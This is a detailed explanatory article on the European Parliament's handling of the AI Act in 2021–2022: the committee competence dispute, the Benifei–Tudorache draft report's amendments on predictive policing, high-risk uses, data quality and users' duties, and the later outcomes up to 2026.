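# The AI Act in the European Parliament, 2021–2022: the committee dispute, the rapporteurs' draft report and the amendments

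## The dispute over which committee would lead, and how it was settled

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk in their use. It banned a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places (identifying people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database). It classed other systems as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Companies could sell these only if the systems met requirements on, among other things, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For chatbots, deepfakes and a few other uses, the proposal required only transparency, so that people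 would know they were dealing with a machine or a synthetic image. It placed no new duties on all other AI but encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

A proposal of this kind becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, agree on the same text. In Parliament, the President first announces to the plenary (the full assembly) which committee will lead on the bill, a step called the referral. The political groups in that committee choose a rapporteur, an MEP who drafts the committee's position and later negotiates on it. The rapporteur publishes a draft report with a first set of changes, other MEPs table amendments, the groups negotiate compromises, and the committee votes. The plenary then votes on the result. The AI Act stalled at the referral because five committees could not agree on how to divide the work.

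### Leading, sharing the lead, and association

Parliament divides its work among twenty standing committees, and an annex to its Rules of Procedure lists each committee's field, or competence. A committee that leads alone controls nearly everything before the plenary stage. Its political groups choose the rapporteur, its members vote on every amendment, and its rapporteur negotiates with the Council. Under the joint committee procedure, Rule 58 at the time, two or more committees hold those powers together. Each has its own rapporteur, but the rapporteurs write one draft report, and the members of all the committees discuss it in joint meetings and decide on it in a single joint vote.

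An associated committee, under what was then Rule 57, does not lead, but it has stronger rights than a committee that only gives an opinion. Where it has exclusive competence over an article, the lead committee must accept its amendments without a vote. Where competence is shared, the lead committee may reject them, but the associated committee can then take them straight to the plenary. It also has a say in the timetable. It does not run the negotiations. Parltrack, a database of Parliament's files, records an official interpretation that only the lead committee exercises the rights of the "committee responsible". The lead committee can vote down amendments from a committee giving an ordinary opinion under Rule 56, and that committee has no special right to take them to the plenary.

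When committees quarrel over a bill, the Conference of Committee Chairs recommends a solution, and the Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the leaders of the political groups, decides.

### From one lead committee to two

IMCO, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, at first treated the bill as its own. On 27 May 2021 its coordinators, the MEPs who speak for each group in the committee, gave the report to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) for two of the points that groups use to obtain reports. The European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2021), the Finnish edition of the minutes with an English annex, lists IMCO as the only committee responsible and LIBE, the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs, as one of four that might give an opinion. The formal referral followed on 7 June, according to the European Parliament's (2023)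 committee report on the bill, though IMCO's staff noted 8 June.

IMCO had reason to be confident that it would lead on the AI Act. On 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission published its proposal, the group leaders had confirmed it as sole lead on the Digital Services Act, a large law on online platforms. They had made LIBE, the legal affairs committee (JURI) and the industry, research and energy committee (ITRE) associated committees. The same committees would soon contest the AI Act. But IMCO also had reason for caution, because the group leaders had shown at that meeting that the committee chairs' recommendations did not bind them. The chairs had recommended that IMCO and the environment committee lead jointly on a bill about batteries, and the leaders gave the lead to the environment committee instead.

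Several committees objected to IMCO's sole lead. LIBE asked for a joint lead under Rule 58, JURI and ITRE each challenged IMCO for the lead, and CULT, the committee on culture and education, wanted only association. Anna Cavazzini (Greens/EFA), who chaired IMCO, wrote to the Conference of Committee Chairs to defend the sole lead and offered the others cooperation under Rules 56 and 57. The committee chairs met by video on 29 September but made no progress, according to the Latvian edition of IMCO's minutes for 11 October (European Parliament, *Protokols*, 2021).

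On 8 October the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended that IMCO share the lead with JURI. LIBE would be an associated committee with shared competences only, level with CULT and below ITRE, which would also have some exclusive competences. On 14 October, *AI regulation* (2021), from the German news service Table.Media, reported that the supposed solution seemed to have rekindled the conflict.

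The decision then slipped. IMCO's staff expected it on 18 November, as they wrote in the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021) for 8 November. When the committee's coordinators met late in the morning of 1 December they were still waiting. That evening the group leaders settled the matter, after what Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) of 2 December counted as seven months of dispute. IMCO's staff later set out the whole sequence, with the exact roles, in the annex to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the minutes for 25 January 2022:

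| Committee | What it wanted | Recommendation, 8 October 2021 | Decision, 1 December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO (internal market) | Sole lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| LIBE (civil liberties) | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO |
| JURI (legal affairs) | The lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated ("Rule 57+"), exclusive and shared competences |
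| ITRE (industry) | The lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Associated, exclusive and shared competences |
| CULT (culture) | Association | Associated, shared competences | Associated, shared competences |

LIBE and JURI had in effect swapped places, and nothing else of substance had changed. The plus sign beside JURI's rule probably means access beyond the standard rights. In the same minutes, "Rule 56+" means an ordinary opinion whose rapporteur may also attend the lead committee's meetings with the shadow rapporteurs, the MEPs who follow a bill for the other groups.

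### How good the claims were

IMCO's staff recorded the outcome without giving reasons, so the merits of the dispute have to be judged from the bill. The Commission based the bill on Articles 114 and 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work, and Article 16 lets it make rules on the protection of personal data.

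Almost all of the bill rested on Article 114. In recital 2 of the preamble, the Commission argued that some member states were already considering national AI rules, that diverging rules would fragment the market, and that uniform obligations would let AI products circulate freely. The internal market is IMCO's subject, and the bill used the same kinds of requirements, conformity assessment and market surveillance as EU product safety law. Article 114 therefore strongly supports an IMCO lead, but it does not prove that the lead belonged to IMCO, because many other laws rest on the same article. They include the Data Governance Act and the bill on a European digital identity, both of which Parliament referred to ITRE.

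LIBE had a much weaker formal claim. In the same recital, the Commission confined Article 16 to the restrictions on live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Read strictly, that justified a strong say for LIBE over that one ban only. The content of the bill gave LIBE a better argument. The Commission's list of high-risk uses included policing, migration, asylum, border control and the courts, and the bill's aims included protecting fundamental rights. LIBE regularly deals with these subjects, whatever their treaty basis. The two lead committees later tried to bring the legal basis into line with this view. Their 2023 report deleted the sentence that confined Article 16 and added a recital basing the regulation more broadly on that article, on the ground that many AI systems process personal data. These changes came after LIBE had won its place, so they were not a reason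 for it.

Neither treaty article helped JURI. Its claim came from its remit, which in an older wording on EU Monitor's *Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI)* page covers "ethical questions related to new technologies", with other relevant committees associated. JURI had also drafted the October 2020 resolution in which Parliament asked for a law on the ethics of AI, and the Commission cited that resolution in its proposal. This is a respectable case for a leading role in AI policy but a weaker one for leading on this bill, because the Commission had written ethics into product requirements and left out civil liability, the part of AI law that falls most clearly to a legal affairs committee.

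ITRE had the weakest claim to lead on the whole bill. Its interests were innovation, small companies and technical standards, which matter in the bill but occupy few of its articles. Its rapporteur still focused on these in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022). The treaty has separate articles on industry and research, but the Commission used neither as a legal basis for the bill.

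If the legal bases alone had decided the matter, IMCO would naturally have been the sole lead, with LIBE holding exclusive competence over police biometrics. The committee chairs did not recommend this arrangement, and the group leaders did not choose it. The leaders seem to have given more weight to what the law would govern than to its legal bases. Party balance may also have mattered, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

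### Who got which articles, and which rapporteurs

Brando Benifei (S&D) of IMCO and Dragoș Tudorache (Renew Europe, the liberal group) of LIBE became the lead rapporteurs on the day of the decision. The rapporteurs for the associated committees were Axel Voss of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group, for JURI, Eva Maydell (EPP) for ITRE and Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) for CULT. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), the Swedish edition of the minutes for a joint meeting on 21 March 2022, marks those three committees with an asterisk to show that they were associated. The environment committee (ENVI) and the transport committee (TRAN) have no asterisk and gave ordinary opinions. The EPP, Parliament's largest group, had two of the three associated rapporteurs but neither of the lead ones. Under the October recommendation, JURI would have supplied the second lead rapporteur,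 and Voss would have been an obvious candidate.

The fullest list of who received which articles comes from a law firm, in a German table of committee responsibilities, Taylor Wessing's *KI-VO* (2023). It assigns these exclusive competences:

- JURI: Article 13 (information for users of high-risk systems), Article 14 (human oversight), Article 52 (transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems) and Article 69 (codes of conduct).
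- ITRE: Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) and Article 55 (support for small companies and start-ups).

CULT had a part in classifying high-risk systems but no exclusive rights, which fits its field, since the Commission had put education on the high-risk list. JURI's share is well corroborated. Table.Media's *AI regulation Parliament wants to process dossier in a rush* (2022) also reported that JURI had exclusive competence over transparency and human supervision, and *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter of the German internet industry association eco, listed transparency, human control and codes of conduct as JURI's areas.

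According to the newsletter, JURI was left with "only individual articles" and Voss was somewhat unhappy with the result. But JURI or ITRE had the final say in committee on three of the seven substantive requirements for high-risk systems in the Commission proposal (Articles 9 to 15). JURI also had charge of the main article on transparency duties and the one on voluntary codes, the only provisions the Commission had proposed for AI below the high-risk level. Benifei and Tudorache led on the law as a whole, but on these points they depended on colleagues from another political group.

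### What the delay cost

IMCO and LIBE held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022. Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) reports that MEPs questioned Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, for two and a half hours. A hearing with outside experts followed on 21 March, and the rapporteurs published their draft report on 20 April, one day short of a year after the Commission's proposal.

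Even an uncontested bill waits several weeks for its referral, so only part of the seven months was avoidable. That part lasted a little under six months, from early June to 1 December 2021.

The Commission's machinery bill offers a fairly good measure of how much the dispute delayed the AI Act. The Commission published both bills on the same day, and IMCO's coordinators assigned both reports at the same meeting in May. The employment committee disputed the machinery bill too, but it wanted a share in the text rather than the lead, so IMCO's rapporteur could draft while the chairs argued. On 1 December, when the AI Act got its lead committees, IMCO was already discussing the amendments to the machinery bill, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021) for that date. MEPs finished tabling amendments to the AI Act only in June 2022. The machinery bill was narrower and easier, so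 the dispute does not explain the whole gap of half a year or more, but it probably explains most of it.

The dispute's effect on the final date of the law is harder to judge. IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint position on 11 May 2023, by 83 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, almost twenty-five months after the proposal. The Council had settled its position in December 2022. If Parliament had started in the summer of 2021, it might have been ready at about the same time. That assumes the later stages would have gone at the same pace, and those stages had other problems, above all some 3,000 amendments.

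Some work on AI continued while the committees argued. Parliament's special committee on AI, which Tudorache chaired, finished its report in March 2022. TRAN named its rapporteur on 4 November 2021, before the dispute was over. ENVI had a draft opinion and amendments to it by the time of the March hearing, a month ahead of the lead committees' draft. But Parliament lost working time from the people who would write its position, because for half a year nobody knew who they would be.

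### New rules, and the same dispute again

The dispute became a standard example of the system's flaws. *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers*, published by Table.Media in October 2022, opened with the AI Act and the wait until 1 December. Parliament did not formally change its Rules of Procedure until 2023. According to Parltrack, Gabriele Bischoff (S&D) drafted the change for the constitutional affairs committee, and it covered both the referral of bills to committees and the procedure for resolving conflicts of competence. A broader reform followed on 10 April 2024. According to Parliament's research service, EPRS (2024), it grew out of a working group proposed by Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, and the committee's report contained 116 amendments to the Rules. The version of the Rules that the European Parliament (2025) published in July 2025 allows a committee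 to give an opinion only with authorisation, and only if the matter falls "to a substantial extent" within its competence. This test should discourage marginal claims, but it does little to resolve disputes over a bill that falls substantially within the competence of several committees.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament's committees again disagreed over who should lead. By 17 December Parliament had settled the dispute by confirming IMCO and LIBE as joint leads, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* for the news service MLex. The new rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari (EPP) and Michael McNamara (Renew Europe). The two committees approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision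 of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*.

The 2025 dispute lasted about four weeks, compared with seven months for the one in 2021, but the new rules do not fully explain the difference. In 2025 Parliament also had a precedent, which it had lacked in 2021, and the bill was much smaller. The precedent seems to have mattered more than the legal basis. The European Parliament's (2026) report on the package cites Article 114 as the basis of the Commission's proposal and does not cite Article 16, on which LIBE's formal claim had rested in 2021, yet LIBE kept its joint lead.

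## What the draft report would have banned or classed as high-risk

Benifei and Tudorache published their draft report less than five months after their appointment. At the joint committee debate on 25 January 2022, the Commission called its bill a potential "international model" and MEPs generally welcomed it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance issue debated in European Parliament committee*. Six outside experts spoke at the hearing on 21 March, according to the European Parliament's minutes: Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Catelijne Muller of ALLAI; Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS; Lukas Klingholz of the German digital association Bitkom; and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups.

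The rapporteurs finished the text on 11 April, according to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, had a copy before the official release and responded to it in *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*. Politico published a leaked version on 21 April, according to EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people in the AI act*, though the European Parliament's official document (2022) is dated 20 April.

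The rapporteurs wrote in the explanatory statement that the draft report covered the points on which they "could easily agree". It therefore included a ban on predictive policing, which both wanted, but left out biometric recognition and regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes in which companies test new AI), which they had not settled. A gap in the draft does not show that either rapporteur was content with the Commission's text on that point.

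### Which systems the law would cover

The Commission had defined an AI system as software that uses one or more listed techniques and generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for a set of "human-defined objectives". The techniques ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Amendment 55 kept the list but added "hypotheses" to the outputs and struck out "human-defined". The deletion would have stopped the maker of a system that works out its own goals from arguing that the law did not apply because no human had defined them.

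Tudorache presented the draft to the committees on 11 May and defended the broad definition, arguing that a narrow one would leave gaps, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Deirdre Clune (EPP) wanted to review definitions that industry and academics found complicated. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, asked lawmakers to narrow the definition to avoid accidentally regulating "traditional technologies".

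This worry was exaggerated for most software, since the definition alone imposed no duties, which depended on what the system was for. The definition did matter for the listed uses, where a bank's old statistical credit model would have counted as AI. But a person wrongly refused a loan is just as badly off whether a simple formula or a neural network made the decision, which favours the rapporteurs' side. The 2024 Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) contains neither the list of techniques nor the words "human-defined", and defines AI mainly by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs.

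Amendment 51 dealt with companies outside the EU. The Commission's proposal covered them if their system's output was used in the Union, and the rapporteurs added systems whose output "affects natural persons within the Union". If a recruiter in New York used screening software to reject an applicant living in Lyon, the Commission's wording might not have applied, because the output was used in New York, but the amendment would have applied. The 2024 Act kept the Commission's test. It did adopt amendment 52's idea of bringing people affected by AI within the scope of the law, but only for people located in the Union.

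In their explanatory statement, the rapporteurs rejected any exemption for general-purpose AI, and Tudorache told the committees on 11 May that he disagreed with arguments from the Council for excluding certain types of AI. But the draft contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* pointed out.

In practice the refusal changed little. The Commission had tied the high-risk duties to a system's intended purpose, so they would not have covered a language model sold for no particular purpose. They would have applied once a company sold it for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants. If a provider could not meet the duties alone, the rapporteurs wanted it to share them with users by agreement. Tudorache assured makers of general-purpose systems that they would bear no "regulatory burden". The 2024 Act went much further and gave providers of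 general-purpose models a separate chapter of duties.

### The ban on predictive policing

The Commission had classed AI systems that police use to make predictions about individuals as high-risk, so police could have used them if the systems met the requirements. Amendment 76 would have banned them. It prohibited the sale or use of an AI system "for making individual risk assessments of natural persons" to judge their risk of "offending or reoffending". It also covered such assessments when used for "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence" from profiling, personality traits or the "past criminal behaviour of natural persons or groups of natural persons".

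The rapporteurs argued in a few lines that such predictions violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence, and carry a particular risk of discrimination. The argument from innocence is stronger in principle than in law. In law, the presumption mainly protects people accused of a crime from being treated as guilty before a conviction, and a risk score is not an accusation of a past offence. The principle is that the state should not restrict people for what they have not done. The argument from discrimination depends on the data. If police have watched some groups more closely than others, their records will overstate those groups' share of crime, and software trained on the records will repeat the error.

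How far the ban reached is easiest to see from cases.

- **A reoffending score.** A program rates a prisoner's chance of committing another crime from age, record and answers to a questionnaire. The amendment clearly banned this. It made no exception for a judge or officer who treats the score as only one factor.
- **A forecast from a group's past crimes.** Police software predicts from a gang's earlier burglaries that its members will commit more next month. The amendment probably banned this too, since it mentioned groups. But if the ban required an "individual" risk assessment in every case, a forecast that named no member would have escaped.
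- **A map of likely burglary locations.** Software marks streets where burglaries are likely, using the places and times of earlier ones. The amendment did not ban this, because the software assesses no person. The map would probably not have counted as high-risk either, since the Commission's police entries concerned natural persons, so it might have carried no duties at all.

Most critics focused on location-based predictive policing, which the draft did not ban. In Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*, Chander of EDRi called the ban "a landmark step" but objected that systems which profile neighbourhoods can increase discriminatory policing of racialised and poor communities. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials made the same objection. In *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making, regretted that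 the draft banned only some predictive policing. The digital rights group Access Now also welcomed a partial ban, in *EU Parliament's draft of AI Act*, but complained that it omitted prediction based on groups or locations. The complaint about groups was overstated, given the amendment's wording.

The critics had a good point about systems that predict where crime will happen. Dignity and the presumption of innocence belong to persons, so they can justify a ban that covers only predictions about individuals. Preventing discrimination can't justify that limit, because police who follow a map built from skewed records send more patrols to the same districts and record more crime there. Police do have to send patrols somewhere, and past crime is relevant to where, so there is a case for regulating these maps rather than banning them. The draft left them neither banned nor regulated.

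The rapporteurs also seem to have created a gap by accident. The Commission's high-risk entry on individual risk assessments included predictions of who might become a victim of crime. Amendment 293 deleted the whole entry because the ban would replace it, but the ban covered only predictions about offenders. Software that flags likely victims of domestic violence could have gone from high-risk to unregulated. The 2024 Act lists such software as high-risk.

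The 2024 Act kept the ban but limited it to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, a limit that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses. The Act also exempted tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts. The European Commission's *Recital 42* gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot justify a prediction on their own. A reoffending score that also uses verified facts about a person's conduct would probably be high-risk under the Act, whereas amendment 76 would have banned it. The ban still does not cover the burglary map.

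### The additions to the high-risk list

Amendments 287 to 297 rewrote Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. Apart from the two policing entries that moved to the list of banned uses, the amendments covered ten kinds of use. Six of the changes survived in some form.

| Use | Draft report | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (287) | Add internet supply and security components | Covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure |
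| Education (288) | Add systems that set learning goals or assign personalised tasks | Covers evaluation of learning outcomes, including to steer learning |
| Children (289) | Add systems for use by children that significantly affect their development | No such entry |
| Credit scoring (290) | End the exemption for small providers | Ended it, but exempted fraud detection |
| Health and life insurance (291) | Add decisions on eligibility | Covers risk assessment and pricing |
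| Emergencies (292) | Add assessment of calls, police dispatch and patient triage | Covers all three |
| Election influence (295) | Add systems that parties, candidates or public authorities use to sway votes | Covers such systems whoever uses them, and referendums |
| Vote counting (296) | Add systems that process or count ballots | No such entry |
| "AI authors" (297) | Add systems that write complex text | Transparency duties only |
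| Deepfakes (297) | Add faked audio and video of real people | Transparency duties only |

The rapporteurs insisted that classing a system as high-risk did not mean they disapproved of it. They thought compliance would make it more trustworthy and more likely to sell.

The Commission had exempted small providers that built a credit-scoring system for their own use, because the effects would be limited in scale. The rapporteurs replied that a biased system can still matter in people's lives, however few people it affects. Their case was strong on this point, because a person whom a small lender wrongly turns down still loses the loan.

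Two entries were too narrow for their purpose. The insurance entry covered decisions on eligibility, so a system that accepted every applicant but tripled the premium for some might not have been covered. The election entry would not have covered a company or lobby group's own attempts to sway voters. The final wording covers both cases, though it exempts tools that only help organise a campaign and do not address voters directly.

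The two entries on synthetic content departed further from the Commission's list, where most uses involved a decision or assessment about a person, such as a grade, a job or a benefit. Amendment 297 listed synthetic-content systems because they could deceive an audience. The text entry covered systems that produce, from "limited human input", complex text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". It named news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles. The rapporteurs feared that such text could manipulate readers or expose them to built-in biases and inaccuracies.

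A program that a newspaper bought for writing news would be high-risk if an editor typed one line, asking for 600 words on last night's council meeting, and published the result without a label, even if every fact were correct. The input is limited, news articles are on the list, and readers will assume that a journalist wrote the article.

If the newspaper labels the article as machine-written, the article no longer falsely appears to be written by a human. But the provider has to know whether the program is high-risk before selling it, and cannot know whether its customers will label the articles. A general chatbot can write the same article from the same line, but its provider could argue that it was not "intended" for this purpose.

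The entry also fit the harm poorly. It would have covered a harmless novel, but probably not thousands of fake product reviews, which are too short and simple to count as complex text. Labels were a better answer to deception about authorship, and the final Act relies on them. Still, the rapporteurs showed foresight in proposing the entry seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The deepfake entry covered audio and video but not still images, so a faked photograph of a politician would have been subject only to the Commission's transparency rule. In July 2026 the EU went further than the rapporteurs had on one kind of deepfake, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent, and on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

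Industry's published reactions were cautious rather than hostile. CCIA Europe welcomed the efforts at legal clarity but warned against "blanket bans". It also asked for a clear method of deciding which systems are high-risk, limited to significant effects on fundamental rights, health or safety. That criticism applied most to the "AI authors" entry. In its *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act*, the German industry federation BDI found many amendments helpful but still wanted significant changes. The 2024 Act met part of industry's concern by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 regulation deferred them, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

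### A power to add whole new areas

No fixed list could anticipate every dangerous use, so the Commission had proposed a power to add uses to Annex III by delegated act. The Commission can adopt such an act without a new law, but Parliament or the Council can block it. Under the proposal, a new use would have to fall within one of the eight areas already in the annex, such as education, employment or policing, and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

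Amendments 78 and 79 deleted both conditions. Amendment 80 would have let the Commission add entire areas if the risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or the Union's values was at least as great as in the existing areas. For example, none of the eight areas clearly covered recommendation systems on social media, so under the proposal the EU would have needed a new law to class them as high-risk. Under amendment 80, the Commission could have added an area for them after consulting affected groups, industry and independent experts and publishing a report on its assessment.

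More than a hundred civil society organisations had set out joint demands for the AI Act in November 2021. The coalition responded to the draft report in Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report* (2022), where it welcomed the wider power and wanted a similar one for the list of banned practices. Both ideas face a serious legal objection, because under the EU treaties a delegated act may change only "non-essential" elements of a law, and the choice of which parts of life to regulate looks essential. The rapporteurs also drafted the change carelessly, deleting both conditions in the Commission's paragraph but keeping the opening words that introduce them.

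The 2024 Act returned to the Commission's approach. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses, but new ones must fall within the eight areas. Only a new law can alter the bans, according to the same report. The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028. When it consulted member states on the existing uses, many saw no need for changes so soon.

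### What the rapporteurs left out

The draft's largest omission was a wider ban on remote biometric identification. The Commission had proposed banning live identification by police, with exceptions, but its ban did not stop police from searching recorded footage and did not cover private companies. Benifei had publicly supported a ban in publicly accessible spaces, and according to EDRi, many shadow rapporteurs also supported one. But Computer Weekly reported that he and Tudorache could not agree, so the draft left the Commission's rules unchanged.

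Caterina Rodelli of Access Now argued that the exceptions were so broad that the ban came close to being a legal basis for the technology. The civil society coalition asked for a ban without exceptions on both live and retrospective identification in public places, whether by public or private bodies. EDRi was less concerned about the omission because it expected Parliament to take a stronger position later. On 11 May, S&D members announced that they would propose bans. The 2024 Act still bans only live identification by police, with exceptions, and permits searches of recorded footage under conditions.

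The draft widened the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnic origin or sexual orientation, but did not ban either. Amendment 64 created the term "biometrics-based data" for signals such as facial expressions, pulse or gait, even where they cannot identify anyone. Without it, a company could have argued that its lie detector used no biometric data because it did not identify the speaker. The 2024 Act dropped the term but achieved much the same effect by removing the requirement of unique identification from its definition of biometric data. It also bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and biometric categorisation that infers certain sensitive traits.

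The coalition had also asked for bans on AI lie detectors and on individual risk assessments in migration procedures, and for more high-risk entries on border surveillance, but the draft contained none of these. It also kept an exemption for AI in the EU's large migration and security databases, which hold data on almost all non-EU nationals who come into contact with the system. The 2024 Act added a high-risk entry for identifying people in migration and border control, but no ban specific to migration. It set a compliance deadline of the end of 2030 for AI already in those databases.

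## What the draft report asked of companies, public bodies and regulators

The Commission proposal put most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, the company or body that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The user, an organisation that uses the system professionally, mainly had to follow the instructions and report problems. (The final Act calls the user a "deployer".) National authorities would enforce the rules, but people harmed by a system would have no right to complain to them. Benifei and Tudorache relaxed one important duty for providers and tightened others. They also gave users more duties, let the Commission take over some cross-border cases and added a right to complain.

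### Data quality, incidents and emergencies

The Commission wanted the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be "free of errors and complete", but no large dataset meets that standard. If a company trains a recruitment tool on 200,000 old job applications, some will contain wrong dates or misspelt employers, whatever the company does. Amendment 96 therefore required data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", given the state of the art, and as complete as possible. In the draft report's explanatory statement, the rapporteurs called error-free data an overall objective and said that most of their clarifications about data and responsibilities took account of industry's concerns. The change took little protection away from the public, since nobody could have met the original standard, and the 2024 Act kept the softer wording.

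Amendment 99 dealt with providers that never see the data. For example, a software company might sell a hospital the tools to build a diagnostic model from the hospital's patient records, which the company cannot inspect. The amendment allowed a contract to make the hospital responsible for any breach of the data rules. That is fair where the hospital has sole control, but it left the outcome to bargaining, and without a contract the company would have stayed responsible for records it could not check. The 2024 Act does not include this provision.

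The Commission's proposal gave providers 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The rapporteurs' amendment 228 would have cut this to 72 hours. Users who identified an incident would also have had to report it. The rapporteurs took the deadline from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach.

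The comparison with the GDPR is weak because a company can often establish quickly that data has leaked, but may need weeks to work out whether its software caused a pattern of wrongful rejections. The definition of a serious incident also included events that only "might have led" to harm. And the GDPR accepts a late report if the company explains the delay, which the amendment did not. Still, 15 days is a long time to allow for reporting a death. The 2024 Act handles this better by keeping 15 days as the general limit but allowing only ten after a death and two after a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

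Amendment 164 deleted an emergency exemption from the conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before selling a high-risk system to show that it meets the requirements. The Commission would have let national authorities allow a system into use before the assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health. The rapporteurs argued that an unchecked system could make an emergency worse if it was biased, inaccurate or open to attack. The civil society coalition welcomed the deletion in a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch, arguing that AI used for public security needs the safeguards more than ever.

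The exemption carries risks, but waiting can also do harm. In a pandemic, a hospital might need new triage software within days, and the rapporteurs had added patient triage to the high-risk list. A temporary permit with close supervision would have met most of their concern. National governments wanted the exemption, and their Council position of December 2022 extended it so that police could ask for permission afterwards in urgent cases. The 2024 Act contains both the exemption and the extension.

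### Sensitive data and the correction of bias

The GDPR generally forbids the processing of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The Commission had included an exception in the AI Act that let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as encryption. Amendment 98 deleted it. The rapporteurs' only justification was that the AI Act "should not constitute a separate legal basis for processing personal data".

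Providers would have found it harder to check for ethnic bias. Suppose the recruitment tool shortlists 32% of applicants of European origin and 18% of equally qualified applicants of African origin. The provider cannot discover the gap without knowing or estimating applicants' origin, and an estimate based on their names would probably count as sensitive data too. The provider could still have checked for bias by sex or age, which are not special categories of data. To check for ethnic bias, it would have needed another legal ground, such as explicit consent, and the applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse.

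A serious argument for the deletion is that permission to collect data on origin or religion gives companies a reason to hold the information someone would need to discriminate, and others may steal or reuse it. But the rapporteurs did not replace the permission with anything, even though their own amendment 95 required providers to take measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". Tighter safeguards would have been better than deletion, which removed the most direct means of finding those biases.

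The legislators eventually chose that answer in the 2024 Act, which restored the permission in Article 10(5) but let a provider use it only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The provider must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The rapporteurs' principle survived as the general rule. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2024 Act left the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, one of which was Article 10(5).

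In 2026 the EU widened the permission that the rapporteurs had wanted to delete for high-risk systems. The permission is now in a new Article 4a, which also covers users of high-risk systems and both providers and users of all other AI systems and models. According to the preamble to the EU's July 2026 regulation, users can cause bias too, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The EU's data protection bodies had advised in January 2026 that processing under the permission should remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text kept the strict necessity test and the existing safeguards. The new rules entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

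### What users would have had to do

The Commission's proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that a person could oversee them. Amendment 137 required users to choose overseers who were "competent, properly qualified and trained" and to give them the necessary resources. This filled a gap, because good design achieves little if an untrained clerk has to approve 400 automated rejections a day. The 2024 Act kept the duty and added that overseers must also have the necessary authority.

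Under Amendment 145, an organisation that used a system from the high-risk list to make decisions about people, or to help make them, would have had to tell those people it was doing so. An employer, for example, would have had to tell applicants that software was ranking them. The 2024 Act adopted this requirement almost unchanged.

Amendment 172 required public authorities, and users acting on their behalf, to register in an EU database before using a high-risk system. The Commission had planned this public database only for providers' entries, which would show that a system existed but not who used it. Under amendment 309, a city council that used software to assess benefit claims would have had to enter, among other things:

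- its own name and that of the system;
- the intended use and the results it hoped for;
- a declaration that the use complied with data protection rules.

The 2024 Act kept registration for public bodies, though police, migration and border authorities use a section closed to the public.

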